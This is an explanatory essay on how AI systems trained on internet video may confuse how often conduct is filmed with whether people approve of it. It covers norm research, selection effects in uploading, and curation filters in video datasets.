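# Frequency versus approval in behavior learned from internet video

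## How common conduct differs from approved conduct

Developers train many AI systems on internet video, including systems that generate video, answer questions about it, or control robots that copy what people do in it. These systems learn how people behave from what people chose to film and upload. What people film differs from what they mostly do, which also differs from what others think they ought to do.

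In *Hollywood in Homes*, Sigurdsson, Varol and colleagues (2016) compared YouTube search results for drinking from a cup, reading a book and opening a refrigerator with footage of ordinary life, and found the YouTube clips entertaining and often atypical. They reasoned that people have little reason to upload boring videos because nobody watches them. A model that learned about drinking only from such clips would greatly overestimate how often people do it in odd ways. It also wouldn't know whether anybody objects to the odd versions. For example, the oddness of pouring a drink over a friend's head doesn't show whether the act is bullying or a joke both people planned.

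### What people do and what people approve of

The social psychologists Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (1990), distinguished the *descriptive norm*, what most people do, from the *injunctive norm*, what most people approve or disapprove of. People easily confuse the two because they usually coincide.

Many people litter even though nearly everybody disapproves of it. In the first of five experiments, Cialdini's team watched 139 visitors to a hospital return to their cars in a parking garage. The experimenters had either cleaned the floor or littered it with handbills, candy wrappers, cigarette butts and paper cups. On the way, each visitor passed an accomplice, who either dropped a handbill in plain view or walked by without dropping anything. The visitor then found a handbill under the car's windshield wiper. There was no trash can in the area, and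 a hidden observer noted whether the visitor dropped the handbill on the ground.

On the clean floor, 14% of visitors littered when the accomplice had only walked by and 6% when the accomplice had littered. On the dirty floor, the figures were 32% and 54%. According to the researchers, the falling handbill drew visitors' attention to the floor, where they could see whether people usually littered there.

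The evidence is stronger for the effect of the floor, with 11% of people littering overall when it was clean and 41% when it was already littered. The evidence for the accomplice's effect is weaker. Neither the fall from 14% to 6% on the clean floor nor the rise from 32% to 54% on the littered one was statistically significant alone; only the contrast between them was. *Social Norms*, an open textbook chapter by Verdugo-Lauterio, Degollado-Cohen and colleagues, describes a 2021 replication in which the state of the floor again mattered, but even one piece of litter could lead people to break the rule, which fits poorly with the 6% figure.

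People disapproved of littering whether the floor was clean or already littered. The experimenters changed only the evidence of what other people do, and behavior changed with it.

A later experiment added evidence of disapproval. The idea came from a windy day when litter blew into a neat line against a wall, as if somebody had swept it, and almost no visitors littered. Cialdini and colleagues then compared scattered litter with litter they had swept into three piles. When the accomplice dropped a handbill, 45% of visitors littered among the scattered trash and 18% near the piles. Visitors could see in both cases that people litter, but the piles also suggested that somebody disapproved. The piles are a *trace of approval*, meaning something visible or audible that depends on whether people approve. In a video, a trace might be a rebuke or an apology.

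Much common conduct follows no norm. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, describe a warm day at the beach when many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it. Only standing in line follows a norm, because people demand that others stand in line but not that they eat ice cream. Norms also vary in strength. People may require an act, suggest it, merely permit it, frown on it or forbid it.

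Frequency and approval can therefore combine in any way, and people film all of the combinations:

| | Approved | Disapproved |
|---|---|---|
| **Common in real life** | A vacation video shows people waiting in line at an ice-cream stand | A dashcam clip shows a driver who slows at a stop sign but doesn't fully stop |
| **Rare in real life** | A phone clip shows a passer-by pulling a stranger out of a freezing river | A prank clip shows somebody snatching a stranger's ice cream and running |

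The bottom row lists the rare conduct that people tend to film. It includes both the most admirable act in the table and a theft, so a learner can't treat rarity as a sign of wrongdoing. The stop sign example shows that common conduct isn't always permitted either.

Ordinary good conduct is also hard to learn from video. Malle and colleagues observe that when people obey a prohibition, there is typically nothing to see. A man who doesn't steal an ice cream, for example, does nothing that anyone would film. Praise is not much help, since it mostly goes to people who exceed a norm rather than to those who merely follow one, such as by waiting their turn.

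### From footage to prediction to action

In *predictive training*, roughly speaking, developers repeatedly hide part of a video, have the model guess the hidden part, and adjust the model to reduce its error. The hidden part is the right answer, so no person has to say what is happening in the video or whether it is acceptable.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model this way on more than 1 million hours of internet video. They cut each clip into small blocks of space and time, dropped some of the blocks, and had the model predict a compact numerical summary of what was missing. Many other models predict the pixels themselves, often those of the next frames. Either way, the score depends only on what the video contains. If a clip shows a man falling off a ladder, a model that predicts he will climb down safely scores worse than one that predicts the fall.

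What such a model is good for depends on what it puts out. A *video generator* puts out frames: it takes an opening image or a written description and produces a plausible continuation. A *video-language model* puts out words, for instance the answer to a question about what happened in a clip. (Assran's team built one by connecting V-JEPA 2 to a language model.) A *robot policy* puts out actions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, write a policy as

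π(aₜ | o≤ₜ, g, cₜ)

which gives the probability of each action a at time t, given everything the robot has observed so far (o), optionally a goal g such as a spoken instruction, and optionally some context c such as a demonstration.

This difference matters for approval because a generator only makes a picture of a man kicking over a trash can, while a policy that copies him actually kicks one over.

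A *world model* predicts what will follow from a given action. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, stress that such a model is not by itself a policy, because something still has to choose the action. But engineers now routinely turn predictive models into policies. Cosmos Policy, one system that *W2A* (2026) describes, started as a pretrained video model and became a robot policy with very few changes to its architecture. So whatever a video model has learned about how people behave could influence how a robot moves.

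The standard way to get a policy from human examples is *imitation learning*. Developers collect observations paired with the actions people took in response, then train the policy to give each action a high probability when it receives the matching observation. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, describe the aim as a policy that accurately models the distribution of behavior in a dataset. Such a policy should match the whole mix of things people did, whether or not they should have done them.

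Internet video lacks half of each pair: it shows the game on the screen but usually not the keys that the player pressed. Baker's team worked around this for the game Minecraft:

1. They hired contractors to play while software recorded every keypress and mouse movement.
2. On 1,962 hours of this they trained a model to infer the action at each moment from the frames before *and after* it, which is much easier than guessing what a player will do next. It got 90.6% of keypresses right.
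3. They ran that model over about 70,000 hours of web video, which gave every frame an estimated action.
4. They trained the policy to imitate the result.

Some players overlay a picture of their controller on their videos, with the pressed buttons lit up. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) used software to read the players' actions from these overlays, which yielded 40,000 hours of labeled play across more than 1,000 games.

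Learning to act from video is harder in kitchens than in games because video of human hands contains no robot commands and, as Wang and colleagues point out, the images can't fully determine the forces involved. Some methods reconstruct the hand's motion and map it onto the robot. Others use the human video only to learn how scenes look and change, and learn actions from other data. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) reports that most systems that combine prediction with action train in two stages, first on large amounts of video without actions and then on data that includes them. V-JEPA 2, for example, trained on a million hours of internet video and then needed less than 62 hours of robot video.

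An action label in any of these schemes records which button the player pressed or where the hand went. Recording whether the player should have pressed it would require a *norm label*, an annotation by a person or a machine that marks whether the conduct is permitted.

### Four quantities and two errors

It is easy to slide between four quantities here. Take people buying ice cream at a busy stand, some of whom cut the line.

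- The *real-life frequency* is the share of buyers who cut the line.
- The *recorded frequency* is how often line-cutting appears among the scenes of people buying ice cream in some body of footage.
- The frequency that a model reproduces is how often line-cutting turns up in its output, whether that output is frames or actions.
- *Approval* is whether the community, or its law, permits or endorses cutting the line.

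The recorded frequency of a behavior can be far from its real-life frequency. Suppose that 10,000 people buy ice cream and 10 of them cut the line. Because line-cutting leads to shouting, bystanders upload half of those incidents but only one in a thousand orderly purchases. The footage then holds 5 line-cuttings and about 10 orderly purchases, so line-cutting has a real-life frequency of 0.1% but a recorded frequency of about 33%.

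In general, let f be the real-life frequency of some conduct, s the chance that an instance of it gets into the footage, and u the same chance for everything else people do in that situation. Then

recorded frequency = f·s / (f·s + (1 − f)·u)

which equals f when s and u are the same, and climbs toward 1 as s outgrows u.

Search results do not measure how often an action is recorded on video. *STAIR Actions* (2018), a dataset paper on everyday home actions, notes that people enter and leave rooms in a great many YouTube videos, but nobody tags the scenes that way. Fouhey, Kuo and colleagues (2017), in *From Lifestyle Vlogs to Everyday Interactions*, call this a discrepancy between the world of reality and the "world of tagged things". A search for people drinking from cups finds videos whose uploaders thought the drinking worth a title or a tag, whereas the whole videos used to train a model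 may include a fair amount of unremarkable drinking in the background.

A model can also reproduce behavior at a different frequency from the recordings. Baker's Minecraft policy built 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, against 5.44 for the contractors, although the contractors were proficient players and may have played differently from the people in the web videos. Developers also deliberately change the mix of behavior in the training data. When Magne and colleagues trained on their raw 71,000 hours, the policy predicted doing nothing too often, so they kept only stretches in which the player was active at least half of the time, which left 55% of the data. Because that filter measured only activity, it would have kept active players whether or not they cheated.

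Two separate errors can arise when behavior is learned from internet video. The first is the *selection effect*, the difference between how often conduct occurs in real life and how often it appears in recordings, which arises because people are more likely to film, upload or keep footage of some conduct than others. The second is treating the frequency of conduct as a sign of approval, which is a mistake even when the frequency is accurate.

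Correcting the selection effect does not correct the other error. If the developers somehow knew s and u, they could weight each clip by one divided by its chance of getting into the footage, which would return line-cutting to 0.1%. That low figure would be consistent with line-cutting being wrong, but it would reflect only how few people do it, because the calculation does not include people's objections.

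In the rest of the table, the same correction would probably make incomplete stops more prominent, because hardly anybody uploads them, and it would reduce the river rescue to almost nothing. The corrected model would match real life more closely, but its frequencies would be a worse guide to approval in both of those cells.

Equal shares of pedestrians could cross against the light in two towns, even if it is legal in one and police fine people for it in the other. A perfect count of crossings would show the same rate in both. Telling the towns apart would require other evidence, such as an officer writing a ticket.

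Frequency is still some evidence of approval. Malle and colleagues include it among the sources from which a robot might estimate how strongly people demand a norm, since people tend to follow stronger norms more consistently. But they also hold that demand for a norm and compliance with it can't be reduced to each other. When a community's norms change, for example, demand sometimes remains strong while compliance is already falling.

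### Pranks, fails, dashcam clips and stunts

The clips that crowd out ordinary conduct are a mixed lot, and "bad behavior" is the wrong name for most of them.

People often stage prank videos. If the victim has agreed to take part, the clip shows a fake theft or assault, which inflates the recorded frequency of these acts even though nobody was wronged. Other pranksters target unsuspecting strangers, and some of what they do is plainly wrong, but their videos can look identical to the staged ones.

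Fail videos mostly show misfortune. A woman who slips on an icy step has broken no rule, and the laughter on the soundtrack doesn't mean people think badly of her. The main worry is that, because these videos are selected for mishaps, a model could learn to expect ladders to tip and wedding cakes to fall. But a model that treated every mishap as misconduct would also misjudge what people approve of.

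Dashcam clips often show misbehavior by someone other than the person filming. The camera runs for the whole drive, and the driver posts the half minute in which somebody else ran a red light. The post may well be a complaint. The clip also records the filming driver's own uneventful driving, so what a system learns from the clip depends on whose behavior it copies.

Stunts are deliberately dangerous, and viewers may admire them for that reason. They usually admire a stunt when it is done by a particular person with particular training. A crowd that cheers a professional for leaping between two rooftops would shout at a child who tried it, and the leap may be trespassing in either case.

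## What gets filmed and uploaded

For a viewer to see a stranger's behavior in a video, the stranger has to do it, someone has to film it, someone has to upload the recording, and the viewer has to come across it. Each step favors some kinds of behavior, and the steps don't all favor the same kinds.

### From an act to an audience

People often behave differently because a camera is running. A prankster who snatches a stranger's ice cream for a video probably wouldn't have done it if no friend had been there to film. A woman who wants to show her kitchen wipes the counter first. Filming can therefore encourage both conduct that people disapprove of and conduct they approve of, before anyone chooses any clips.

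Most people start filming either because they expect something worth recording, such as a friend about to jump off a roof, or because something has already started. In the second case, the recording lacks the beginning. A bystander who hears shouting and reaches for a phone might catch the second punch but miss the first punch and the insult before it, so it is hard to tell from the video who was in the wrong.

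Whether a recording goes online depends heavily on whose conduct it shows. A driver will happily post a clip of a stranger running a red light, but has good reason to delete a clip of their own car doing the same. Online footage therefore probably contains too much conspicuous wrongdoing by strangers and too little quiet wrongdoing, such as padding an expense claim, which often only the wrongdoer could have filmed.

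Viewers spend most of their time on a small share of what others upload. Their attention also affects what gets uploaded next, because people copy popular clips, film themselves reacting to them and cut them into compilations. A spectacular fall down a flight of steps can therefore appear in dozens of videos, while an uneventful walk down the same steps appears in one at most.

### How the steps multiply

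The earlier formula for recorded frequency becomes simpler in terms of odds, meaning the number of times people do something for each time they don't. With f again standing for the real-life frequency of some conduct, and s and u for the chances that this conduct and everything else get into the footage:

odds in footage = f / (1 − f) × s / u = odds in life × ratio of recording chances

Suppose that 1 act in 100 breaks a rule, and that people are 200 times as likely to upload a violation as an act that follows the rule. The odds that an act breaks the rule are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 200 gives odds of 200 to 99 among uploaded clips, so about two in three show a violation. Both inputs are illustrative, not measured.

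A factor of 200 can result from much smaller ratios, because the ratios at separate steps multiply. If bystanders are 10 times more likely to film a violation, and those who have filmed one are 20 times more likely to upload it, the combined ratio is 200. The table shows how common the same 1-in-100 conduct would look under other ratios.

| Ratio of recording chances (s / u) | Share of clips that show the conduct |
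|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 200 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 91% |

The top row describes conduct that people avoid recording, such as their own embarrassing lapses.

Running the calculation backward is much harder. Suppose a viewer finds a violation in two clips out of three, which makes the odds 2 to 1. If a violation is 200 times as likely to be recorded as an act that follows the rule, about 1% of real acts are violations. If it is 20 times as likely, about 9% are, and if it is only twice as likely, half are. The clips fit all three ratios equally well. To find the right one, somebody has to compare the footage with a record of what people do that wasn't selected for interest.

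### Paying people to film dull videos

Sigurdsson and colleagues needed videos of ordinary household scenes to train computer vision systems. They concluded from their YouTube searches that boring videos have "no reason to be uploaded", so they paid people to make some.

They recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and split the work as a film crew might:

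1. A worker saw the name of a room, five objects and five actions, and wrote a short script about one or two people doing something realistic and commonplace with two of each.
2. A worker acted out a script at home and filmed it, in about 30 seconds.
3. Other workers watched the video and picked the matching script out of a lineup, to check that the scene showed what it should. Further workers then labeled the actions.

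The result, a dataset called Charades, contains 9,848 videos by 267 people on three continents.

In a pilot, nobody agreed to film themselves until the pay reached $3 per video. The researchers later got the base pay down to $1, but only by adding a $5 bonus for a first submission, another for recruiting a friend, and further bonuses for every fifteenth video. Pranksters, by contrast, film without being paid. The $3 is a crude sign of how small u can be for a scene like folding a towel, although some workers may have minded showing strangers their homes more than the tedium.

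People in the search results do ordinary things in odd ways. Charades fixes that problem, but a count of its clips still can't show how often people fold towels in real life. Sigurdsson's team chose the objects and actions partly by counting words in 549 movie scripts, and offered them to the writers at random. They observe that the words in their dataset are spread fairly evenly, whereas in the natural world a few things are very common and most are rare.

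Commissioned footage would be an even worse guide to how often people break rules. Someone asked to write a realistic, commonplace scene will probably describe making a sandwich and leave out the roommate who ate the last of the bread. The footage may therefore show too little misconduct, while YouTube shows too much.

### Reporting bias and the bystander who helps

Researchers who work with text encountered this problem earlier. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used the term *reporting bias* for the mismatch between how often people write about something and how often it happens. They worried about software that learns facts about the world by counting what texts mention. In the text they examined, "murdered" appeared far more often than "blinked", and "was late" far more often than "was punctual", because writers leave out what readers will take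 for granted.

Video should have less selection bias than text, because a writer has to decide to mention each thing, while a camera records whatever is in front of it. A father who films his daughter blowing out the candles also films eight guests waiting for their cake, whether or not he cares about them. The choice of events is still selective, since somebody has to decide to film the party.

Researchers have counted how bystanders respond to street violence in footage not meant for an audience. In 1964 newspapers reported that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York for half an hour without helping. Later work has cast doubt on the story, but it led to decades of experiments on the *bystander effect*, the finding that a person is less likely to help when others are present. The story also gave many people the impression that victims of street violence can expect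 no help from a crowd.

In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues checked this against surveillance footage from the centers of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. Camera operators in these cities had instructions to record every conflict, from animated disagreements to serious violence. From 1,225 clips, the researchers kept 219 that showed a conflict between at least two people clearly enough to code, with no police present at the start. They counted it as intervention when a bystander made calming gestures, blocked or pulled away an aggressor, or comforted or helped a victim.

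At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and an average of nearly four did so. The intervention rate did not differ significantly between the three countries, even though people consider central Cape Town much less safe than the other two locations. Each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would intervene by about 10%.

Other ways of recording violence have produced very different rates of bystander intervention. Philpot's team cites a 1983 study of official assault files in which bystanders tried to mediate in 10.8% of incidents, a 2017 study of police files with a rate of 73.8%, and studies in bars where observers saw somebody calm things down in 26% to 40% of fights. The team attributes much of the difference to files and observers missing details of chaotic scenes. Selection could also contribute, since a quarrel that a friend breaks up after the first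 shove is presumably less likely to end in a police report.

A viral clip of bystanders just standing there during a beating leaves an impression much closer to the Genovese story. Such clips probably understate how often people help, because the person filming is a bystander who isn't intervening, and a video in which nobody helps provokes more outrage. But Philpot and colleagues compared their figure with news stories and earlier research and did not code a sample of viral clips, so their study doesn't show how much the clips understate helping.

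Their footage is also selective, because an operator had to notice each conflict and the cameras covered nightlife and business districts, where many bystanders may have been drinking. The definition of intervening is generous too, since an open-handed gesture counts. But the footage had no sound, so the researchers missed anyone who only said "leave him alone". Even so, only a very large error could bring the 90.9% intervention rate down to the level of the Genovese story.

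At least one bystander helped in 90.9% of the conflicts, but on average about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than 4 helped, so roughly three in four did not intervene. A system that copied a randomly chosen bystander from this footage would usually not intervene.

The researchers call intervention "the norm", which in Cialdini's terms is a descriptive norm. Their count doesn't show whether the people who held back did anything wrong. If four people are already pulling at two fighters, a fifth may not be needed and might make things worse.

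### Cameras that save only the jolt

Some cameras do part of the selecting automatically. Many dashcams record continuously and overwrite their oldest footage. When a sensor detects a change in the car's motion above a set threshold, such as when the driver brakes hard or something hits the car, the dashcam protects the seconds just before and after from being overwritten. Some cameras in company vehicles send only these clips to the company.

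This filter can be severe. A driver who spends 300 hours a year on the road and sets off the sensor ten times, for 20 seconds each, would have 200 seconds of protected footage out of more than a million seconds of driving, or about one part in 5,400. Nearly all of that footage would come from moments when something was going wrong or seemed to be, so anyone who took it for a sample of ordinary driving would expect an emergency every 20 seconds.

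The sensor responds to force, regardless of fault. If a child runs into the road and the driver brakes in time, the camera keeps the clip even though the driver did the right thing. Potholes set it off too. Driving through a red light at a steady speed causes no jolt, so the next hour of driving overwrites the recording. This kind of camera therefore over-records mishaps and near-misses but can miss some of the most dangerous violations. The s / u ratio for a smooth red-light violation might be no higher than 1.

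Clips that a dashcam saves when it senses a jolt have different biases from clips that drivers choose to post, even when both come from the same model of camera. If someone runs a red light without causing a jolt, the camera won't save the clip automatically, but a driver who is annoyed enough may save and post it.

### Ordinary conduct that people record anyway

A fair amount of ordinary behavior still gets recorded, and YouTube is the best evidence of this.

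Most people know YouTube through search results, recommendations and famous channels, all of which favor popular videos. In *Dialing for Videos*, McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) drew a random sample instead. They tried random video addresses until they found ones that existed, much as pollsters dial random phone numbers. According to the research group's own summary, *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, 2023), they also used software to detect the language of the audio and coded a subset of the videos by hand for content.

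Zuckerman and McGrady (2026) argue in *Quotidian Web* that a random sample of YouTube gives varied portraits of everyday life around the world. They call YouTube an "accidental archive" and compare it with the ruins of Pompeii, which preserve details of daily life that nobody set out to save. They argue that people misjudge the site partly by generalizing from its popular content.

Popular videos are far from typical of what gets uploaded. In a January 2024 article for *The Atlantic*, McGrady reported that videos with at least 10,000 views made up less than 4% of uploads but drew nearly 94% of all views. On average, then, a video in that group had several hundred times as many views as one outside it.

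The selection formula works for views as well. Suppose that pranks make up 1% of uploads and that the average prank video gets 300 times as many views as the average video of anything else. The odds of 1 to 99 become 300 to 99, and pranks take about 75% of the views. A person who browses the site and a person who samples it at random would then give wildly different accounts of what is on it, and both would be accurate. (Which account a training dataset resembles depends on how its developers choose videos.)

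The random samples also undercut part of what Sigurdsson's team said about boring videos. People do upload them, presumably to show a grandmother the school play or simply to store the recording, though the team was roughly right that such videos have no viewers. The team mainly observed that a search engine didn't return them.

In *Identifying Visible Actions in Lifestyle Vlogs*, Ignat, Burdick and colleagues (2019) searched for videos of people's routines, an approach Fouhey's team had introduced. They did this because a search for "drinking tea" mainly brings up oddities such as dogs or birds drinking it. A search for "my morning routine" returned more than 28 million results, and somebody who films a morning routine is likely to drink some tea in it.

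Researchers took 21 hours of video, 177 videos from ten channels, and extracted 14,769 possible actions from what the vloggers said. Paid annotators judged that 4,340 were real actions visible on screen. On average, five minutes of video showed about thirty such actions. Few would have been worth a video of their own. They got recorded because they happened during something the vlogger wanted to show.

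Incidental recording of this kind can greatly change how common violations appear in footage. In the earlier example, 200 of 299 clips, or 67%, showed a violation. Suppose that every clip shows six acts, about as many as a minute of vlog, and that each of those 200 clips contains one violation and five acts that break no rule. The footage then contains 1,794 acts, of which 200, or 11%, are violations, which is still eleven times the real-life figure of 1%. Whether ordinary conduct looks rare in footage therefore depends partly on whether one counts clips or acts.

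Vlogs have their own selection effects. Ignat's team picked channels whose owners describe what they are doing in detail, and dropped stretches with little movement. The vloggers also chose how to present themselves. A morning routine on YouTube may well include lemon water and leave out half an hour of scrolling in bed. If so, vlogs overrepresent conduct that people approve of, which is the opposite of the bias in prank channels.

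Much of what vlogs record also has little to do with norms. Few people care whether someone puts the soup in the freezer before or after wiping the stove. Approval matters most for conduct between people, often strangers, such as waiting in line or stopping for pedestrians, and someone filming alone in a kitchen won't record much of it. Such conduct is more likely to appear in street scenes, travel videos and the uneventful parts of dashcam recordings.

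So the general claim that compliance goes unrecorded is false. People record a lot of it without meaning to, though few others watch it. How much of any particular kind is recorded remains an empirical question, but it is getting easier to investigate. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026), in *TubeStats and TokStats*, describe tools for drawing random samples from YouTube and TikTok. A researcher could use such a sample to count how many of the pedestrians in view cross against the light, and compare the result with a count at real crossings.

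### The case for extreme moments

Pim de Witte thinks this kind of selection can be an advantage. He founded Medal, an app for sharing video game clips, and in October 2025 he launched General Intuition, which uses such clips to train AI agents, at first for games and eventually for robots. Players tend to save the moments that went very well or very badly, and de Witte argues that these are especially useful for training.

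The Medal app is always running, and when the player presses a button, it saves the last 15, 30 or 60 seconds, de Witte explains in Naavik's podcast interview *Inside General Intuition's Push to Build Embodied AI Agents* (2025). It also stores descriptions of what the player did, such as moving forward. Medal puts the total at more than 2.5 billion clips a year.

A thousand hours of driving down an empty road in a racing game contain little that the first ten didn't. An agent that has to cope with skids needs examples of them, and a random sample of play might contain very few. The notes to Latent Space's *World Models & General Intuition*, another podcast interview with de Witte, mention "negative events" as part of the company's route from imitation to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties. Clips of failures are useful for that, as long as the system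 can tell they are failures.

De Witte believes that in games "you can separate a good action from a bad action," as he says in Sources' October 2025 newsletter *A new bet on what comes after LLMs*. Medal's data include events such as scored goals. De Witte told Naavik that the company also trains with information about players' skill, so that game studios will be able to set how good a bot is.

But players usually press the button after seeing the outcome, which distorts the apparent chance of success. Suppose 2 long shots in 100 go in, and players save half of their goals but only 1 in 100 of their misses. For every 100 shots, the clips will contain on average 1 goal and 0.98 misses, so a shot that nearly always fails will seem to succeed about half the time. The clips would still be good for learning how a long shot works, but they would be a bad basis for deciding whether to try one unless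 the developers corrected for the selection or let the agent practice.

De Witte's argument about skill is fairly convincing, but it doesn't address approval, because "good" and "bad" here mean that an action did or didn't help the player win. If a player with excellent aim shoots his own teammates to annoy them, his clips show a highly skilled player, and he might save them because his friends found them funny. The label "player hit" would be correct but wouldn't show that the rest of the team was furious. If the recording includes their voices, the shouting is evidence that they disapproved, but de Witte's distinction between good and bad actions doesn't require a system to use it.

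Games also enforce many of their rules in software. A player usually can't move a chess piece illegally or drive through a wall, so a lot of misconduct is impossible and the score is a decent measure of how well somebody played. Outside games, a man can get his ice cream sooner by cutting the line, which counts as a good move if judged only by the result.

Medal says it is building a feature that learns from the moments people clip and then makes clips automatically in every game. The software would apply players' preference for extreme moments to hours of play that no player had chosen to save.

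## How training collections change the mix

Before training a model on a website's videos, developers usually select some of them, cut them into clips, discard many of the clips, write descriptions of the rest and decide how often the model will see each kind. Papers on training data usually report how many clips a step removed, but seldom how many of those clips showed people following or breaking rules. Readers therefore mostly have to infer which conduct remains in the training data from how each step works.

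### Finding the videos

An older collection, YT-Temporal-180M, shows how much the choice of videos matters. In *MERLOT*, Zellers, Lu and colleagues (2021) gathered its 6 million YouTube videos for a model that learned from frames and speech together. They started from YouTube's pages on 18 topics, such as science and home improvement, added vlog, cooking and how-to channels, and followed links between channels until they had about 50,000. They dropped channels with fewer than 10,000 total views, mainly to protect the privacy of people who post for a small audience.

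That rule favored professionals. When the team checked 100 of the videos by hand, they found that news studios had made 29, YouTubers with more than 100,000 subscribers 26, media companies 24, and small YouTubers only 8. The rule excluded most of the school plays and birthday parties that hardly anybody watches, which removed a lot of ordinary conduct from the collection.

Zellers and colleagues estimated that local broadcast news made up 30% of what their filters selected. They also used software to group words from 55,000 transcripts into topics, several of which were about crime. They warned that local news, at least in the United States, spends a lot of time on crime, sometimes covering it in a racist and sensationalized way, and that a model could learn the same patterns. But they had a reason to keep the news, since a model trained on their mixed collection scored 6.5 percentage points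 higher on a test of visual common sense than one trained on an equal-sized collection of only instructional videos.

The share of news and the crime topics were measured, but how they affect what a model learns about conduct is less clear. A report about a robbery usually shows a reporter next to police tape and perhaps a few seconds of security footage, so the collection probably contains much more talk about crime than pictures of it. The talk is also mostly disapproving, with "court", "judge" and "prison" among one topic's most common words. A model that learns from speech could overestimate how common crime is while also getting plenty of evidence that people object to it. A model that learns only from frames would miss most of that evidence.

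More recently, developers have also chosen videos by their resemblance to videos they already like. Assran and colleagues did this for V-JEPA 2 with a YouTube collection of about 1.4 million hours:

1. They cut the videos wherever the scene changed and dropped scenes shorter than 4 seconds, which left 316 million.
2. An image model turned the middle frame of each scene into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for scenes that look alike, and software sorted the scenes into 1.5 million clusters.
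3. The team matched the videos from four research datasets to these clusters in the same way. They kept a cluster only if at least one of those videos landed in it.

About 210,000 clusters remained, containing 115 million scenes, or 36% of the total. A model trained on these scenes scored an average of 1.4 points higher on tests of action and object recognition than one trained on the uncurated scenes. *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (2026) describes a similar mix of retrieval and balancing for a collection of 24 million video samples, so the approach is still in use.

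A frame from the middle of a scene may show a line at a counter but usually not whether somebody is about to cut it. Retrieval therefore probably keeps or drops clips of orderly and disorderly lines together. It changes the mix of situations in the training data more than the mix of behavior within each situation. The exceptions are acts that look distinctive in a still frame, such as a leap between rooftops. Whether retrieval keeps those clips depends on whether the research datasets contain anything similar.

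### Cutting, captions and sound

Cutting videos into clips probably does little to the balance between rule-breaking and compliance, but it can separate an act from people's response to it. An edited prank video might show the prankster snatching an ice cream in one shot and the victim's angry face in the next. Software that cuts at every change of shot would put them in different clips. Most of V-JEPA 2's training used 4-second clips and the final phase used 16-second clips, so even in an unedited video, an apology half a minute after the act would fall outside the clip.

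Developers then replace the uploader's text. For its first Cosmos models, which generate video for training robots and cars, the chip company NVIDIA had another model describe each clip, focusing on material facts. According to *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), this means the video model doesn't have to adapt to many styles of text. Suppose a driver posts a clip titled "Idiot runs red light". The new caption might be "A white car crosses an intersection", which is accurate but leaves out the red light and the uploader's opinion.

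NVIDIA also edits sound. In *Cosmos 3* (2026), its engineers explain that narration often describes a video without being part of the scene, which makes it hard for a model to learn what sounds an event causes. For one stage of training, they therefore kept speech if it matched the lips of a visible face. When speech filled at least 5% of any other clip, they removed the voices and rewrote the caption to match the new soundtrack. This produced 6 million clips with speech and 12.8 million without.

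Removing longer off-camera speech makes sense for teaching a model what a slamming door sounds like, but rebukes often come from the person holding the camera. A single shout of "Hey, there's a line!" might survive in a long clip. A longer telling-off from behind the phone would disappear and go unmentioned in the caption, while the line-cutting would remain.

### Filters that drop still clips

Filtering can remove nearly all of the video in a collection. For Cosmos-Predict2.5, NVIDIA cut 35 million hours of video into more than 6 billion clips. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) reports that about 4% of the clips passed the filters, compared with 30% for the first Cosmos model.

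Some common filters probably remove more misconduct than compliance. The first Cosmos model's filters dropped clips with abrupt camera motion, which is common when bystanders film fights, and clips with a lot of added text, which is common in prank and fail compilations. Removing near-duplicates, which cut that model's training data by about 30%, also removes some of the repeated copies of a spectacular fall. None of these papers counted fights or falls, so these effects are inferred.

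Filters against stillness probably have the opposite effect. *Cosmos 3* rejects static videos, *Summer-22B* (Ryu and Han, 2026) aims to keep only "high-quality, dynamic, and visually engaging clips", and *World-in-Context* (2026) discards clips that show "static stagnation". Developers have good reason to filter this way, because many still videos are slideshows, title screens or album covers with a song playing, and a generator that learns from them may produce frozen pictures. But the filters may also remove clips of people waiting, yielding or standing in line, because these people don't move much.

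Many of these filters rely on *optical flow*, an estimate of how far each point in the picture moves from one frame to the next. *PrimeSim* (2026) gives a typical score for a clip V:

M(V) = 1/(T − 1) × Σₜ [ 1/|Ω| × Σₚ ‖uₜ(p)‖ ]

Here T is the number of frames, Ω is the set of pixels, and uₜ(p) is the movement at pixel p between frame t and the next. The score is the average movement over all pixels and frames.

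A dashcam in a car waiting at a red light might record cross traffic that covers 4% of the picture and moves 4 pixels per frame, but only half the time. The score is then 0.04 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.08. If the driver runs the light instead, the entire view moves, say by 3 pixels per frame, and the score is 3. A filter that removes clips scoring below 0.2 would keep only the clip of the driver running the light.

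If a filter keeps 30% of the clips in which drivers wait at a red light and 90% of those in which they run it, the odds that a clip shows a violation triple. If 1% of the original clips showed violations, about 3% of the remaining clips do.

A filter can have this effect even if it removes few videos overall. In *Swap Attention in Spatiotemporal Diffusions for Text-to-Video Generation* (2023), a threshold of 0.2 on average flow removed 3.71% of videos. That total gives little information about any particular kind of conduct. If waiting at lights made up 0.1% of the videos, the filter could have removed every instance and still removed only 3.71% in total.

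None of these papers reports how much waiting, yielding or queuing its filter removed, and such a count may not exist. Making one would take fairly little work. Researchers could label a few thousand clips of crossings and shop counters, run a standard filter over them, and compare the mix of labels before and after filtering.

The loss may be modest, because the score depends heavily on camera movement. If a tourist films a line of people while walking past it, the whole picture moves and the clip passes, but a clip of the same line from a fixed camera may fail. *MAGI-1* (2025) notes that its flow measure underestimates motion when people move in front of a still background. Stillness is also an imperfect sign of compliance, because a still clip can show a violation, such as a car parked across a wheelchair ramp, and a clip with motion can show good behavior, such as someone rushing to pull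 a child out of the road.

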